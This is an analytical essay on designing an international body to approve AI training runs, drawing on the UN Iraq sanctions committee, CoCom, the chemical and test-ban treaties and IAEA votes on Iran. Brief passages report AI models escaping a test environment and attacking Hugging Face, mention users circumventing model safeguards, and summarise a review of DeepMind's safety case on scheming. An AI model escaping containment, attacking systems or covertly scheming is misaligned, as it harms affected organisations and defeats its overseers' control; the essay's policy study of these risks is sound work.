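From 1990 to 2003 a committee of the UN Security Council, known to diplomats as the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it, controlled what Iraq could import. The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait. Under the oil-for-food programme, agreed in 1996, Iraq could sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and civilian equipment. Each of the Council's 15 members had a seat on the committee and could put almost any contract on hold. According to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*,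 a member could maintain a hold indefinitely.

In November 1999 the committee was holding 389 contracts worth $1.042 billion, according to UN lists cited by Reuters (1999). The United States alone had blocked 337 of them, Britain alone 29, and the two together 23. Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reported that the value of contracts on hold had reached a record $5.3 billion by February 2002. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, put it at $5.1 billion in April, across more than 2,100 contracts. The United States was responsible for about 90 per cent of the holds. For comparison, the Council had approved contracts worth more than $23 billion since the programme began.

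Members usually said that technical details were missing or that Iraq might put the goods to military use, according to UN News' *Iraq*. New holds in one week covered diesel locomotives, FM transmitters, water pumps and generators. Among the contracts GAO reviewed, a $34 million order for water trucks was awaiting details of the trucks' materials and load capacity. Another contract, for oil-well equipment, included detonators and explosive charges.

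In March 2000 James Cunningham, the deputy American ambassador to the UN, told the Council that more than a third of about 1,000 American holds were waiting for information from suppliers. He admitted that in 339 cases the information had arrived but American officials had not yet reviewed it, because staffing had not kept up with the number of contracts. Officials had just re-examined about 90 holds and decided to lift about 70, though they had started with the most questionable ones. UN oil experts complained the same month that holds had no time limits, and that suppliers could not answer a reason as vague as "dual usage concern". They also found members placing holds on kinds of spare parts that the committee had approved in an earlier round.

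Syria's ambassador accused members of blocking contracts for political reasons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). Cunningham denied any political or commercial motive. His denial has some merit. About 60 American officials checked the contracts, and no other member was as thorough. Iraq had also forced UN weapons inspectors to leave in 1998 and was earning billions of dollars from smuggled oil. A government worried about Iraqi weapons would have placed many of these holds in good faith. But good faith does not explain why hundreds of answers sat unread. The backlog hurt Iraq and its suppliers rather than the United States, so Washington had little incentive to hire more reviewers.

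The comparison with AI has limits, because the Council had already declared Iraq a threat and some friction was intended, whereas members of an AI body would be reviewing each other. A rival could still use the same tactic of asking for details and then not reading the answers.

### The goods list of 2002

Until May 2002, Iraq could not import a product unless the UN had permitted it. That month the Council adopted resolution 1409, which let Iraq import any civilian product that was not on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses. Members could place holds only on listed items, and one suspicious item no longer delayed the rest of a contract.

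The resolution also set a deadline for each stage. The UN's Iraq office had ten working days to register an application, and UN and IAEA experts had another ten to check it against the list. If they found a listed item, the applying government had ten working days to contest the finding, and the committee then had ten to decide. If the experts or the committee missed their deadline, the application was approved. A listed item that raised no questions would therefore take about 40 working days, or eight weeks. Previously, one member could have delayed it indefinitely.

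The experts and the committee had to explain adverse decisions in writing, and the submitting government could ask for reconsideration if it had new information. Officials told GAO they expected the changes to eliminate contract holds, but the procedure had not yet taken effect.

Some of the argument moved to what belonged on the list, which MEED describes as a 332-page checklist. The United States and Russia had needed to strike a deal over its most contentious part. The Council revised the list that December, with Russia and Syria abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). An AI body that limited holds to listed techniques or capabilities should expect the same fight over what to list.

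### CoCom and the charge of commercial gain

From 1950, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to restrict sales of strategic technology to communist countries. CoCom had no treaty and relied on a gentlemen's agreement. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed product, such as a powerful computer, needed an exception that every member had to approve, so any member could delay an ally's sale.

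Members had 18 days to decide on an exception, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). If they did not, the case automatically moved back two weeks, and after that the requesting country could allow further weekly extensions. The United States broke these limits more than any other member. American auditors examined 76 requests it received in 1977 and found that it reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members. Its delegates often could not explain why, and some of its export officials did not know the deadlines existed.

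Refusals were rare. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, members approved 836 and rejected 31, applicants withdrew 44, and 176 were still pending. More than five times as many requests were pending as had been rejected, though many of the pending ones were probably recent. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests. None of the 31 came from American exporters, although they had submitted 419 of the total.

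European officials suspected that the United States was protecting American companies. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a country without a new product would block a competitor's sale until it could offer one too. They also complained that the United States separately licensed the resale of goods containing American technology, which could delay a French export while an American company pursued the customer. West German officials mostly complained about delay, unclear criteria and unpredictable decisions.

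The best-known case was a $600 million nuclear power station that a West German company, Kraftwerk Union, planned to build at Kaliningrad in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, saying that the Soviets had never accepted on-site IAEA inspections. In March 1976 West Germany announced the end of the project. It blamed a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin, but many people suspected that the American objections had killed it. Westinghouse, an American competitor, was reportedly interested in the same deal, which gave the United States a possible commercial motive. But Britain had objected too, and the safety argument was serious.

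Other evidence counts against the charge. American exporters also faced delays, and American controls were stricter than CoCom's. In 1978 President Carter refused a licence for Sperry-Univac, an American company, to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French firm eventually got the contract. No American application failed, but this is unsurprising because the United States was unlikely to veto its own applications and had already screened its exporters at home. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the accusations might be "entirely unfounded" and noted that Europeans were increasingly blaming slow American procedures.

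Slow procedures seem the better explanation for most of the delays. A stronger test would compare waiting times for products that American companies also sold with times for products they did not, but the published totals do not separate the two. A German exporter who lost a customer after months without an answer was harmed just as much if the cause was incompetence. The suspicion itself also did harm, even though these countries were allies with a common opponent, and the United States and China would start with much less trust.

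### Two stops in 2026

A recent US case gives a rough idea of how a short stop affects an AI developer, although it did not involve an international body. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use two models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The government was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but switched both models off. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the department let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

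The suspension lasted 18 days, or about 0.6 months. It affected access to models that Anthropic had already trained and released, so f was probably low, though not necessarily zero, because the company's foreign employees also lost access. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) cites critics who said the shutdown gave Chinese developers valuable time, but it does not measure how much. Even if the order had stopped all of Anthropic's progress, the loss under the formula would have been less than three weeks.

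Accascina, a former UN development official, points out that the White House decided on both the suspension and the selective release. He describes European frustration at depending on choices made in Washington. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that a state that already delays its own companies' models would also delay other countries' models if it had a seat on an approval board.

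OpenAI's stops in August were voluntary and concerned training. In July its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the American government that it would delay the release, perhaps the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models over such a danger.

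On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards but gave no total. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause therefore stopped only part of the company's progress, so f was below 1. If it stopped half, OpenAI lost about a week of lead.

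Monitoring continues to use computing power after the pause. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors while models are running. An approval body that imposed a similar condition would slow a developer down without putting anything on hold. Experts told Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing, excluding the pause.

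Competitors did not have to wait while OpenAI paused. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies' pauses lasted weeks and ended once they had addressed a stated concern. A rival on an approval board would do more damage by starting a new hold whenever the last one ended.

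### Limits on repeated holds

A deadline did not prevent delay at CoCom, because its most powerful member ignored it. In 2002, the committee on Iraq began approving applications automatically if nobody acted by the deadline. This rule also stops members from delaying an application by postponing a meeting, because the deadline applies whether or not they meet.

A cap on the total time an application can spend on hold, no matter who requests the holds, would work better than a limit on the length of each hold alone. The loss depends on H × n, so a rival could get around a limit on length by asking for more holds. Allowing each member only one hold would not help much, since fifteen members could place fifteen holds and allies could take turns. If the total is capped at two months and f is 0.5, the applicant loses at most one month. The drawback for safety is that a frivolous hold early in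 the process could use up time that reviewers need for a serious problem later.

Limiting reviewers to one request for information per stage would prevent them from asking for documents one at a time. Under the 2002 procedure, experts and committee members could ask for more information and had a fixed time to assess the answer, but the rules did not expressly stop them from asking again. A strict limit would be dangerous for AI, because a good answer may reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to ask about. The body could allow a second request about something new in the answer, but somebody impartial would have to decide what counted as new.

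Requiring written reasons for holds does very little harm to safety. Applicants learn what to fix, and the requirement would have exposed many of the vague holds that the UN's oil experts criticized. It also makes it easier to check whether a government treats its rivals and its friends alike. But a competent rival can write a persuasive reason, so the requirement works better against laziness than against deliberate obstruction.

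Negotiators can also reduce f. The 2002 rules let the harmless part of a shipment proceed, and an AI body could similarly let a company prepare data or run small experiments while part of its plan was on hold. The body would have to check that the small experiments did not add up to the run under review.

Governments could instead remove the power to hold up applications. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, let each member decide on its own exports. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese buyers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine serves an industry that was losing sales, but the example still suggests that members with no means of delaying one another may end up with no common control.

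### Applicants that withhold evidence

The main safety objection to deadlines is that they reward an applicant for saying little. A developer knows far more about its planned run than the reviewers do. It could leave out a worrying test result, answer questions slowly, or send thousands of pages just before the deadline. If the run is then approved automatically because reviewers haven't decided in time, the least cooperative developers would get the least scrutiny.

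The 2002 procedure dealt with part of this problem by stopping the clock while the applicant owed information. After 90 days without an answer, the application became inactive, and after another 90 days it lapsed. The same rule could protect an AI body from a slow or evasive developer. But it would also let a hostile reviewer stop the clock by asking for something that takes months to produce or by declaring every answer incomplete. Neither the applicant nor a rival government can safely be given the final decision on whether a file is complete.

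Stopping the clock also does not help when reviewers do not know that evidence exists. The treaty could void an approval if the developer had concealed a relevant result, and could require staff to swear that the file was complete. The body could also reopen a case during training, which the Iraq committee could not usefully do once a lorry had crossed the border. A rival could abuse this power too, so the same cap on total holding time would have to cover reopened cases, except where concealment was proven.

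Even an honest applicant may need more time than a deadline allows. The Iraq experts' ten working days equal OpenAI's two-week pause, but OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for longer, even though it had full access to its own models and strong reasons to hurry. Outside reviewers would be slower. A limit of several months would give them a fairer chance to finish, but with f at 0.5, every two months they used would shorten the applicant's lead by one month.

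## Voting rules, vetoes and what happens when no decision is reached

A deadline protects an applicant only if the treaty specifies what happens if the board misses it. Under approval by vote, an application cannot proceed until enough members vote yes, while under approval by default it succeeds unless enough members object in time. Negotiators must also decide how many votes are enough and whether abstentions count. Together, these choices determine the size of the blocking coalition, the smallest group of members that can block an application.

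A rule that makes it hard for rivals to stop a safe run also makes it hard for anyone to stop a dangerous one. Suppose a board has 35 members and a run goes ahead unless *b* of them object. Any 36 − *b* members can then ensure that it goes ahead by declining to object. If one objection is enough to stop the run, all 35 members must decline to object. If it takes 24 objections, 12 members can ensure that the run goes ahead, and if it takes 35, the applicant's own government can do so alone. Each increase of one in *b* means that a hostile rival needs one more member to block a run and a reckless developer needs one fewer to protect it.

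### Two applications before a 35-seat board

Two hypothetical votes on a board the size of the IAEA's illustrate this. In Case A, a company from a state with many enemies applies for a safe run. Ten members vote for it, 13 vote against and 12 abstain. In Case B, a company from a state with a few loyal allies applies for a dangerous run. Five members vote for it, 20 vote against and 10 abstain. "Safe" and "dangerous" describe how the runs would turn out, which the members cannot know for certain when they vote.

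| Rule | Objectors needed to stop a run | Case A: safe run (10 for, 13 against) | Case B: dangerous run (5 for, 20 against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a majority of those voting | As many as its supporters | Refused, wrongly | Refused, rightly |
| Approval unless two thirds of those voting object | Twice as many as its supporters | Approved, rightly | Refused, rightly |
| Approval unless two thirds of all members object | 24 | Approved, rightly | Approved, wrongly |
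| Consensus to approve | 1 | Refused, wrongly | Refused, rightly |
| Consensus to refuse | 35 | Approved, rightly | Approved, wrongly |

Majority approval and consensus approval both stop the dangerous run, but they also let the hostile members stop the safe one. Requiring 24 objections to refuse a run easily protects the safe one. It also lets the dangerous run through, although four fifths of the votes cast were against it, because the ten abstentions have the same effect as votes in favour. Requiring consensus to refuse a run, as the WTO does to reject a ruling, would let every run through, since the applicant's home state would never join in refusing it.

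Requiring consensus for approval can amount to a ban. During the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, and its ambassador suggested a strict application and approval procedure for them. Iran's draft would have allowed such an explosion if four fifths of the treaty's members agreed. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history by a disarmament research group, several states were interested in Iran's idea because they thought nobody would ever meet the condition. Under the stricter final text, a review conference must agree by consensus, and the members must then amend the treaty without a single vote against. A government offered consensus approval for its AI training runs could reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to ensure they were never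 approved.

### Small changes that reverse the result

Only one rule in the table, approval unless two thirds of those voting object, decides both cases correctly, and it does so because of the numbers chosen. Under this rule the board refuses a run when objectors outnumber supporters by at least two to one. The safe run has ten supporters and 13 objectors, so it would take 20 objectors to block it. But if four supporters abstain, the 13 objectors have 68 per cent of the 19 votes cast, and the board refuses a safe run although no additional member has objected. A rival with trade or aid to offer might well find four governments willing to abstain, because an abstention is easier to explain to an ally than a hostile vote.

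Supporters of the dangerous run can use the same method. If six of the ten abstaining members vote in favour, the result is 11 for and 20 against. The objectors' share falls to 65 per cent, which is too low to block the run. The run would also go ahead if four objectors changed sides instead.

Negotiators could add a minimum, so that a refusal needs two thirds of the votes cast and also at least 15 objections. The safe run would then proceed even after its four supporters abstained, because only 13 members object to it. But supporters of the dangerous run could prevent a refusal by persuading just six of its 20 opponents to abstain. That run would proceed with 14 votes against it and 5 in favour, whereas the board would have refused it without the minimum.

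The IAEA Board's quorum is 24, so any 12 members can prevent a decision by staying away. If an AI board copied this quorum and approved runs by vote, the safe run's 13 opponents could block it this way even if they expected to lose the vote. If runs were instead approved by default, absence would help the applicant. The dangerous run's five supporters and the ten members who would rather not take sides could all stay away, leaving the 20 objectors without a quorum, and the run would start when the deadline passed. A treaty can prevent this by letting members object in writing without a meeting.

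No voting threshold can separate dangerous runs from safe ones if both attract the same votes. If a popular country applied for a dangerous run and got the same result as the safe run in Case A, with 10 for, 13 against and 12 abstaining, every rule in the table would treat the two runs alike. The rules can work only if members object more often to dangerous runs, which depends on the quality of the evidence they receive and their willingness to follow it.

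Negotiators who cannot avoid both approving dangerous training runs and blocking safe ones have to compare the harm from each error. Suppose one in twenty of the applications that divide the board is dangerous. Approving all twenty lets one dangerous run through, while refusing all twenty blocks 19 safe ones. Approving them all is better only if a dangerous run does less than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Someone who thinks AI could kill most of humanity would put the ratio far above 19 and accept many wrongful refusals. A government that mainly fears losing its lead to a rival would put it much lower. Two governments could therefore disagree about the voting rule even if each trusted the other to vote honestly.

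### Recounting the votes on Iran

The IAEA's Board needed only a simple majority to censure Iran, and a stricter threshold could have changed the outcome. The June 2026 figures come from Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026), and the September figures come from The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

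| Vote | For and against | Share of votes cast | Share of all 35 members | Two thirds of votes cast | Two thirds of all members (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, June 2025, November 2025 | 19 to 3 | 86.4% | 54.3% | Passes | Fails |
| June 2026 | 21 to 3 | 87.5% | 60.0% | Passes | Fails |
| September 2026 | 23 to 3 | 88.5% | 65.7% | Passes | Fails |

If the Statute had required two thirds of all members, the Board would not have found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and the referral to the Security Council would have failed by one vote. Only the February 2006 referral, which received 27 votes, would have passed. If decisions had required consensus, Niger alone could have stopped the referral.

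In September 2026, 12 members did not vote in favour, the minimum needed to prevent a majority of 24. If an AI treaty required 24 votes to approve a training run, a similar group could block one without most of its members having to oppose it openly. If the treaty required 24 objections to refuse a run, the same 12 could let a dangerous one through.

The recount assumes that members would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is doubtful. Members could abstain with little consequence when the sponsors were sure to win. If the sponsors had needed 24 votes in September 2026, they would have tried harder to persuade the eight abstainers and might have won one more vote, perhaps by softening the text. A higher threshold would also have made each undecided member's vote more valuable, giving the great powers more reason to pressure small states.

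### Inspections under two treaties

Two arms-control treaties set opposite defaults for inspections of suspected violators. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets the inspection go ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Executive Council members decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the Council's size as 41, so stopping an inspection takes 31 objections, and it proceeds if 11 members do nothing.

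Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the text published by CTBTO (2023), the organization preparing to put the treaty into effect. This means 22 members can prevent an inspection by not voting. If about half of each council supported an inspection, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead but the nuclear test inspection would not. Requiring the same share of votes as the test-ban treaty, 30 of 51, would mean 21 votes on the IAEA's Board. The June 2026 resolution on Iran would just have passed, and the three resolutions that received 19 votes would have failed.

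Diplomats called these arrangements "red light", where inspectors go unless the council stops them, and "green light", where they wait for permission. The Acronym Institute recounts that the United States would have preferred a red light for the test ban too. It argued that requiring a vote would lead to politicking and delay while evidence disappeared. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several non-aligned countries feared that opponents would use inspections to harass them or spy on their military sites. They wanted each inspection to need approval from two thirds or three quarters of the council.

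In May 1996 the chairman of the talks proposed a simple majority, which the United States said it could accept. China made clear that it could not sign the treaty without a higher threshold. Britain, France and Russia would accept three fifths. After direct talks with China that August, the United States agreed to 30 votes, just short of three fifths. This is a rare case in which a wary power identified the voting rule it feared, got most of the change it wanted, and then signed. However, China has never ratified the treaty, so it is not a full participant.

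The reasons for the chemical rule are harder to establish. The convention's text suggests that speed mattered most, since the Council's discussions are not allowed to delay an inspection and the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. A violator can move or destroy chemicals quickly. Fear of harassment cannot fully explain why the treaties differ, because China, Russia, India and Pakistan all joined the chemical convention. They probably regarded their nuclear test sites as more sensitive than their chemical plants. The test ban also provides for a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, so its council would usually have some shared evidence when it voted.

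Neither rule has really been tested. In the chemical convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until every state on a fixed list has ratified it, according to the entry-into-force article in CTBTO's online text. Several have not, so its council has never voted. The threat of an inspection that almost nobody can block may have deterred some violations. Governments may also have found a public accusation too politically damaging to make, whatever the voting rule.

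The Chemical Weapons Convention is not a direct precedent for approving AI training runs by default, because its default lets inspections go ahead and so favours scrutiny, while default approval of runs favours the developer. An AI treaty could adopt both defaults, allowing training runs and data centre inspections to go ahead unless many members object. A rival could then check what a developer was doing but could not easily stop it. This would suit a government that feared having its runs blocked more than having its secrets stolen.

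During the test-ban talks, Australia proposed that the voting rule for inspections depend on the evidence. An inspection based on the treaty's own sensors would go ahead unless two thirds of the council objected, but one based only on a country's own intelligence would need two thirds in favour. Negotiators did not adopt the proposal. On an AI board, an objection based on the body's own tests could need fewer votes than one based on a rival's secret information. This would make it harder to block a training run with unproven allegations, but it would let through a dangerous run if only an intelligence service knew of the danger.

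The test-ban treaty also changes the default during an inspection. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. Their work then continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour. An AI treaty could likewise require a vote to start a training run, then let the run continue past each checkpoint by default. This would prevent a rival from waiting until a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars before obstructing it. But if dangerous abilities appeared late in training, a slow or divided board would fail to stop the run. Requiring a new vote at each checkpoint would catch such a run more often, but it would also let a rival obstruct a company after it had spent the money.

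Both treaties allow penalties for abusive inspection requests. The test-ban council could make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. An AI board could apply similar penalties to members that repeatedly lodged baseless objections. These might deter a lone troublemaker but not a hostile majority, because the majority would decide which objections were abusive and could punish an honest minority for objecting.

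### Vetoes for leading AI states

A government with a leading AI industry might demand a veto as a condition of joining. It could use a veto over approvals to block rivals' projects, but it would need a veto over refusals to stop rivals from blocking its own. The MIRI draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes over approvals, so each can stop the other's dangerous projects but cannot prevent the other from obstructing its safe ones.

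A leading state would need a veto over refusals to protect itself from weaponization of the approval process. The veto would let its safe runs go ahead even if all 34 other members objected. It would also let its dangerous runs go ahead, and those are the most important ones to stop because leading states train the most capable models. If the veto also covered allies' applications, a single ally with a veto could block the refusal of the dangerous run in Case B. Russia and China can already shield Iran from new UN sanctions in this way, according to Khaleej Times. Countries with neither a veto nor an ally that holds one would get no protection.

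Negotiators could limit the veto to a state's own runs, which would at least stop great powers from shielding their clients. They could also let 30 members override it. But six members could then prevent an override by not objecting, and the United States or China could probably always find five others.

Mutual vetoes between two rivals have a mixed record. In nuclear arms control, they worked while both sides wanted the treaty to work. The START I treaty had a joint commission in which Washington and Moscow both had to agree. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two governments resolved their disputes over that treaty there or through ordinary diplomacy. Its successor, New START, had a similar commission. By January 2023 the United States was complaining that Russia had not met in it since October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month.

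A veto over rule changes can let dangerous activity through without anyone having to defend it. Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export-control lists need consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. A member of an AI body could likewise block a proposal to lower the computation threshold for review, and the board would then never vote on dangerous runs below the existing threshold.

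### Separate majorities for each bloc

Under a double-majority rule, a refusal would need a majority in each of several blocs, so no alliance could outvote another. The body that licenses deep-sea mining has a similar rule. If the 35 seats on an AI body were held by 14 partners of the United States, 9 partners of China and 12 unaligned countries, a refusal would need objections from at least 8 of the US partners, 5 of China's partners and 7 of the unaligned countries.

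If the safe run in Case A is American and its ten supporters are all American partners, at most four members of that bloc can object. Blocking the run would take eight, so it is approved. If the dangerous run in Case B is Chinese and its five friends all belong to the Chinese bloc, only four of that bloc's nine members can object, one too few to block it. The run goes ahead even though 20 of the board's 35 members voted against it. Those 20 objections would block the run only if exactly eight came from American partners, five from Chinese partners and seven from unaligned countries.

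Requiring double majorities for refusals protects any country with a loyal bloc, whether or not it has its own veto. But they also let through dangerous runs that a whole bloc wants, perhaps because its members expect to share in the military or economic benefits. If the rule applied to approvals instead, either bloc could stop the other's safe runs, and the fear of weaponization would worsen.

Voting rules based on blocs give little protection to a country whose own bloc dislikes it. In the test-ban talks, Middle Eastern delegations objected to Israel's place in their regional group, but it stayed there. Each region nominates most of its own council members, so a hostile region might never have nominated Israel. Negotiators therefore had one seat in each region filled by alphabetical rotation. They also required consensus to move a country from one group to another, which makes such moves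 very hard. An AI treaty with fixed blocs would have the same problem when alliances shifted, and governments such as India's or Saudi Arabia's might refuse to be put in any bloc.

### Competitors without a vote

Under both inspection treaties, neither the country requesting an inspection nor the country to be inspected can vote on the request. An AI board could similarly bar the applicant's home state and competing states from voting. This would protect applicants from governments with a direct commercial or military interest in delaying them.

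Excluding only the home state and its main rival would change little. In Case A, it would turn a vote of 10 to 13 into one of 9 to 12, and a majority would still refuse the safe run. To reverse the result, the treaty would have to exclude four more opponents, which would leave 9 to 8. Those opponents might be allies of the rival with no AI industry, so a rule that excluded only competitors would not cover them. If the rule also excluded allies, somebody would have to decide which states counted as allies.

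Recusal can also cause problems with voting thresholds. If a refusal requires 24 objections, excluding two members leaves only 33 who can object. If a refusal requires two thirds of the votes cast, excluding the home state may leave the applicant with no supporters, so a single objector could stop the run if everyone else abstained. On the two-member Council in the MIRI draft, recusal would leave nobody to decide an American or Chinese case.

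The dangerous training run most likely to be approved is one whose risks only competitors understand. A country whose own laboratory had trained a similar model might know that such a model could escape its test environment, while members without such a laboratory might see nothing unusual in the application. The test-ban treaty lets the parties to a case join the discussion but not vote. A similar rule would partly address the problem by letting a competitor present its evidence, though the other members would have to decide whether to trust it.

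### A right to leave

A state that can leave the treaty can limit how long a hostile board holds it back. Members of the test-ban treaty may withdraw on six months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized their supreme interests. Finke suggested four months for an AI agreement, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He had in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly starting to catch up, and he would leave out the right to withdraw if no such country existed.

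If a state withdraws because the board is abusive, the notice period works like one long hold. If a hold stops half of a developer's progress, the state loses two months of lead during a four-month notice period and three months during a six-month one. A country seven months ahead would still be four or five months ahead when it left. The right to withdraw is probably the most reliable protection a leading power has, because it does not depend on anyone else's vote. It is worth much less to a country that imports its chips and could lose its supply by leaving.

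A right to withdraw also allows a determined government to carry out a dangerous training run if it is willing to wait. After other members refused the run in good faith, the government could give notice, prepare its data centre and start training on the day the treaty no longer bound it. Other members would know this when they voted, and they might approve a risky run to keep a great power in the treaty. That power would then have an informal veto, even if the treaty gave it no formal one.

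North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many governments still do not recognize the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after concluding that the treaty prevented it from building defences it needed. Each government wanted to leave more than it feared the consequences, and was able to do so.

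Negotiators could delay withdrawal after a safety refusal. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could keep a state bound for a year after the board refused one of its runs, which would give other members time to strengthen their defences or negotiate. But a hostile majority could keep a rival in the treaty indefinitely by refusing one application after another.

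## Who judges the evidence, and who can appeal

Even a well-chosen voting rule fails if members vote for their friends and ignore the evidence. A common answer is to have technical experts, not diplomats, decide by applying criteria that everyone accepted in advance. But somebody still has to write the criteria, choose the experts, decide which evidence to admit, interpret the results and hear complaints, and a rival can try to influence each step.

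### A fixed computing threshold

The simplest criterion is a numerical threshold. If developers need permission only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, an assessor who dislikes an applicant can do little except check the arithmetic. The imagined company's run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the threshold no matter who owns the company.

The counting rules still leave some discretion. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on pre-training, the first long training run on large datasets, but think governments may later have to cover further training and the use of finished models. A rule that counted only pre-training would favour a country whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers can also spread one run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so somebody has to decide which sites to add together.

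A more serious weakness is that a fixed threshold soon stops matching the danger. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold of T₀ has to fall to T₀ / gᵗ after *t* years to catch the same capability. The MIRI draft estimated a factor of three. At that rate, a developer could match the imagined company's model a year later with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and soon after that with a run too small to need permission. The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

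| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | Threshold needed after two years | Threshold needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Factor of 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Factor of 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Negotiators could write a yearly reduction into the treaty so that nobody could move the threshold to hurt a particular company. But they would have to guess *g*. If they assumed it was three and it was actually four, the threshold would be about three times too high after four years and would miss dangerous runs. If it was actually two, the threshold would be about five times too low, and many harmless projects would need permission.

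Somebody must therefore be able to correct the schedule. The treaty could limit the size of each correction and exempt applications already filed, so that a rival could not lower the threshold just as a competitor prepared to start. But capped corrections might be too slow to keep up with a sudden breakthrough in efficiency.

### How far experts agree on safety cases

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before development could proceed. They use computation as a proxy for danger because they think AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that approach. A safety case addresses danger directly, so a small run that used a risky new technique would get close attention, while a large but harmless one could pass.

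Experts largely agree on using safety cases as the format, but much less on what should go into them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases now feature in the policies of leading developers and in international research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus. The same paper sets out to rethink how researchers argue that a model's aims match its developers' intentions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) labels two questions about testing "Lack of Consensus": how to keep tests valid and reproducible as models change quickly, and how to infer real-world effects from test results.

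A review of one published safety case illustrates how much room this leaves. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

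*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the case. They praised its clarity and the decision to publish it, but they could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the "model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

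The reviewers then disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. But only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital lost less than half the amount they set as the financial threshold. An assessor who set the threshold at $400 million would count both failures as severe, and one who set it at $5 billion might count neither.

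These criticisms seem fair, and DeepMind may have meant the case only as exploratory research. But a competitor trying to block an application could have written much the same list. Under the reviewers' method, Assurance 2.0, a sound case leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. A hostile assessor would therefore need to establish only one such doubt, and there are many in so young a field. A friendly assessor could approve the same file by choosing narrower definitions.

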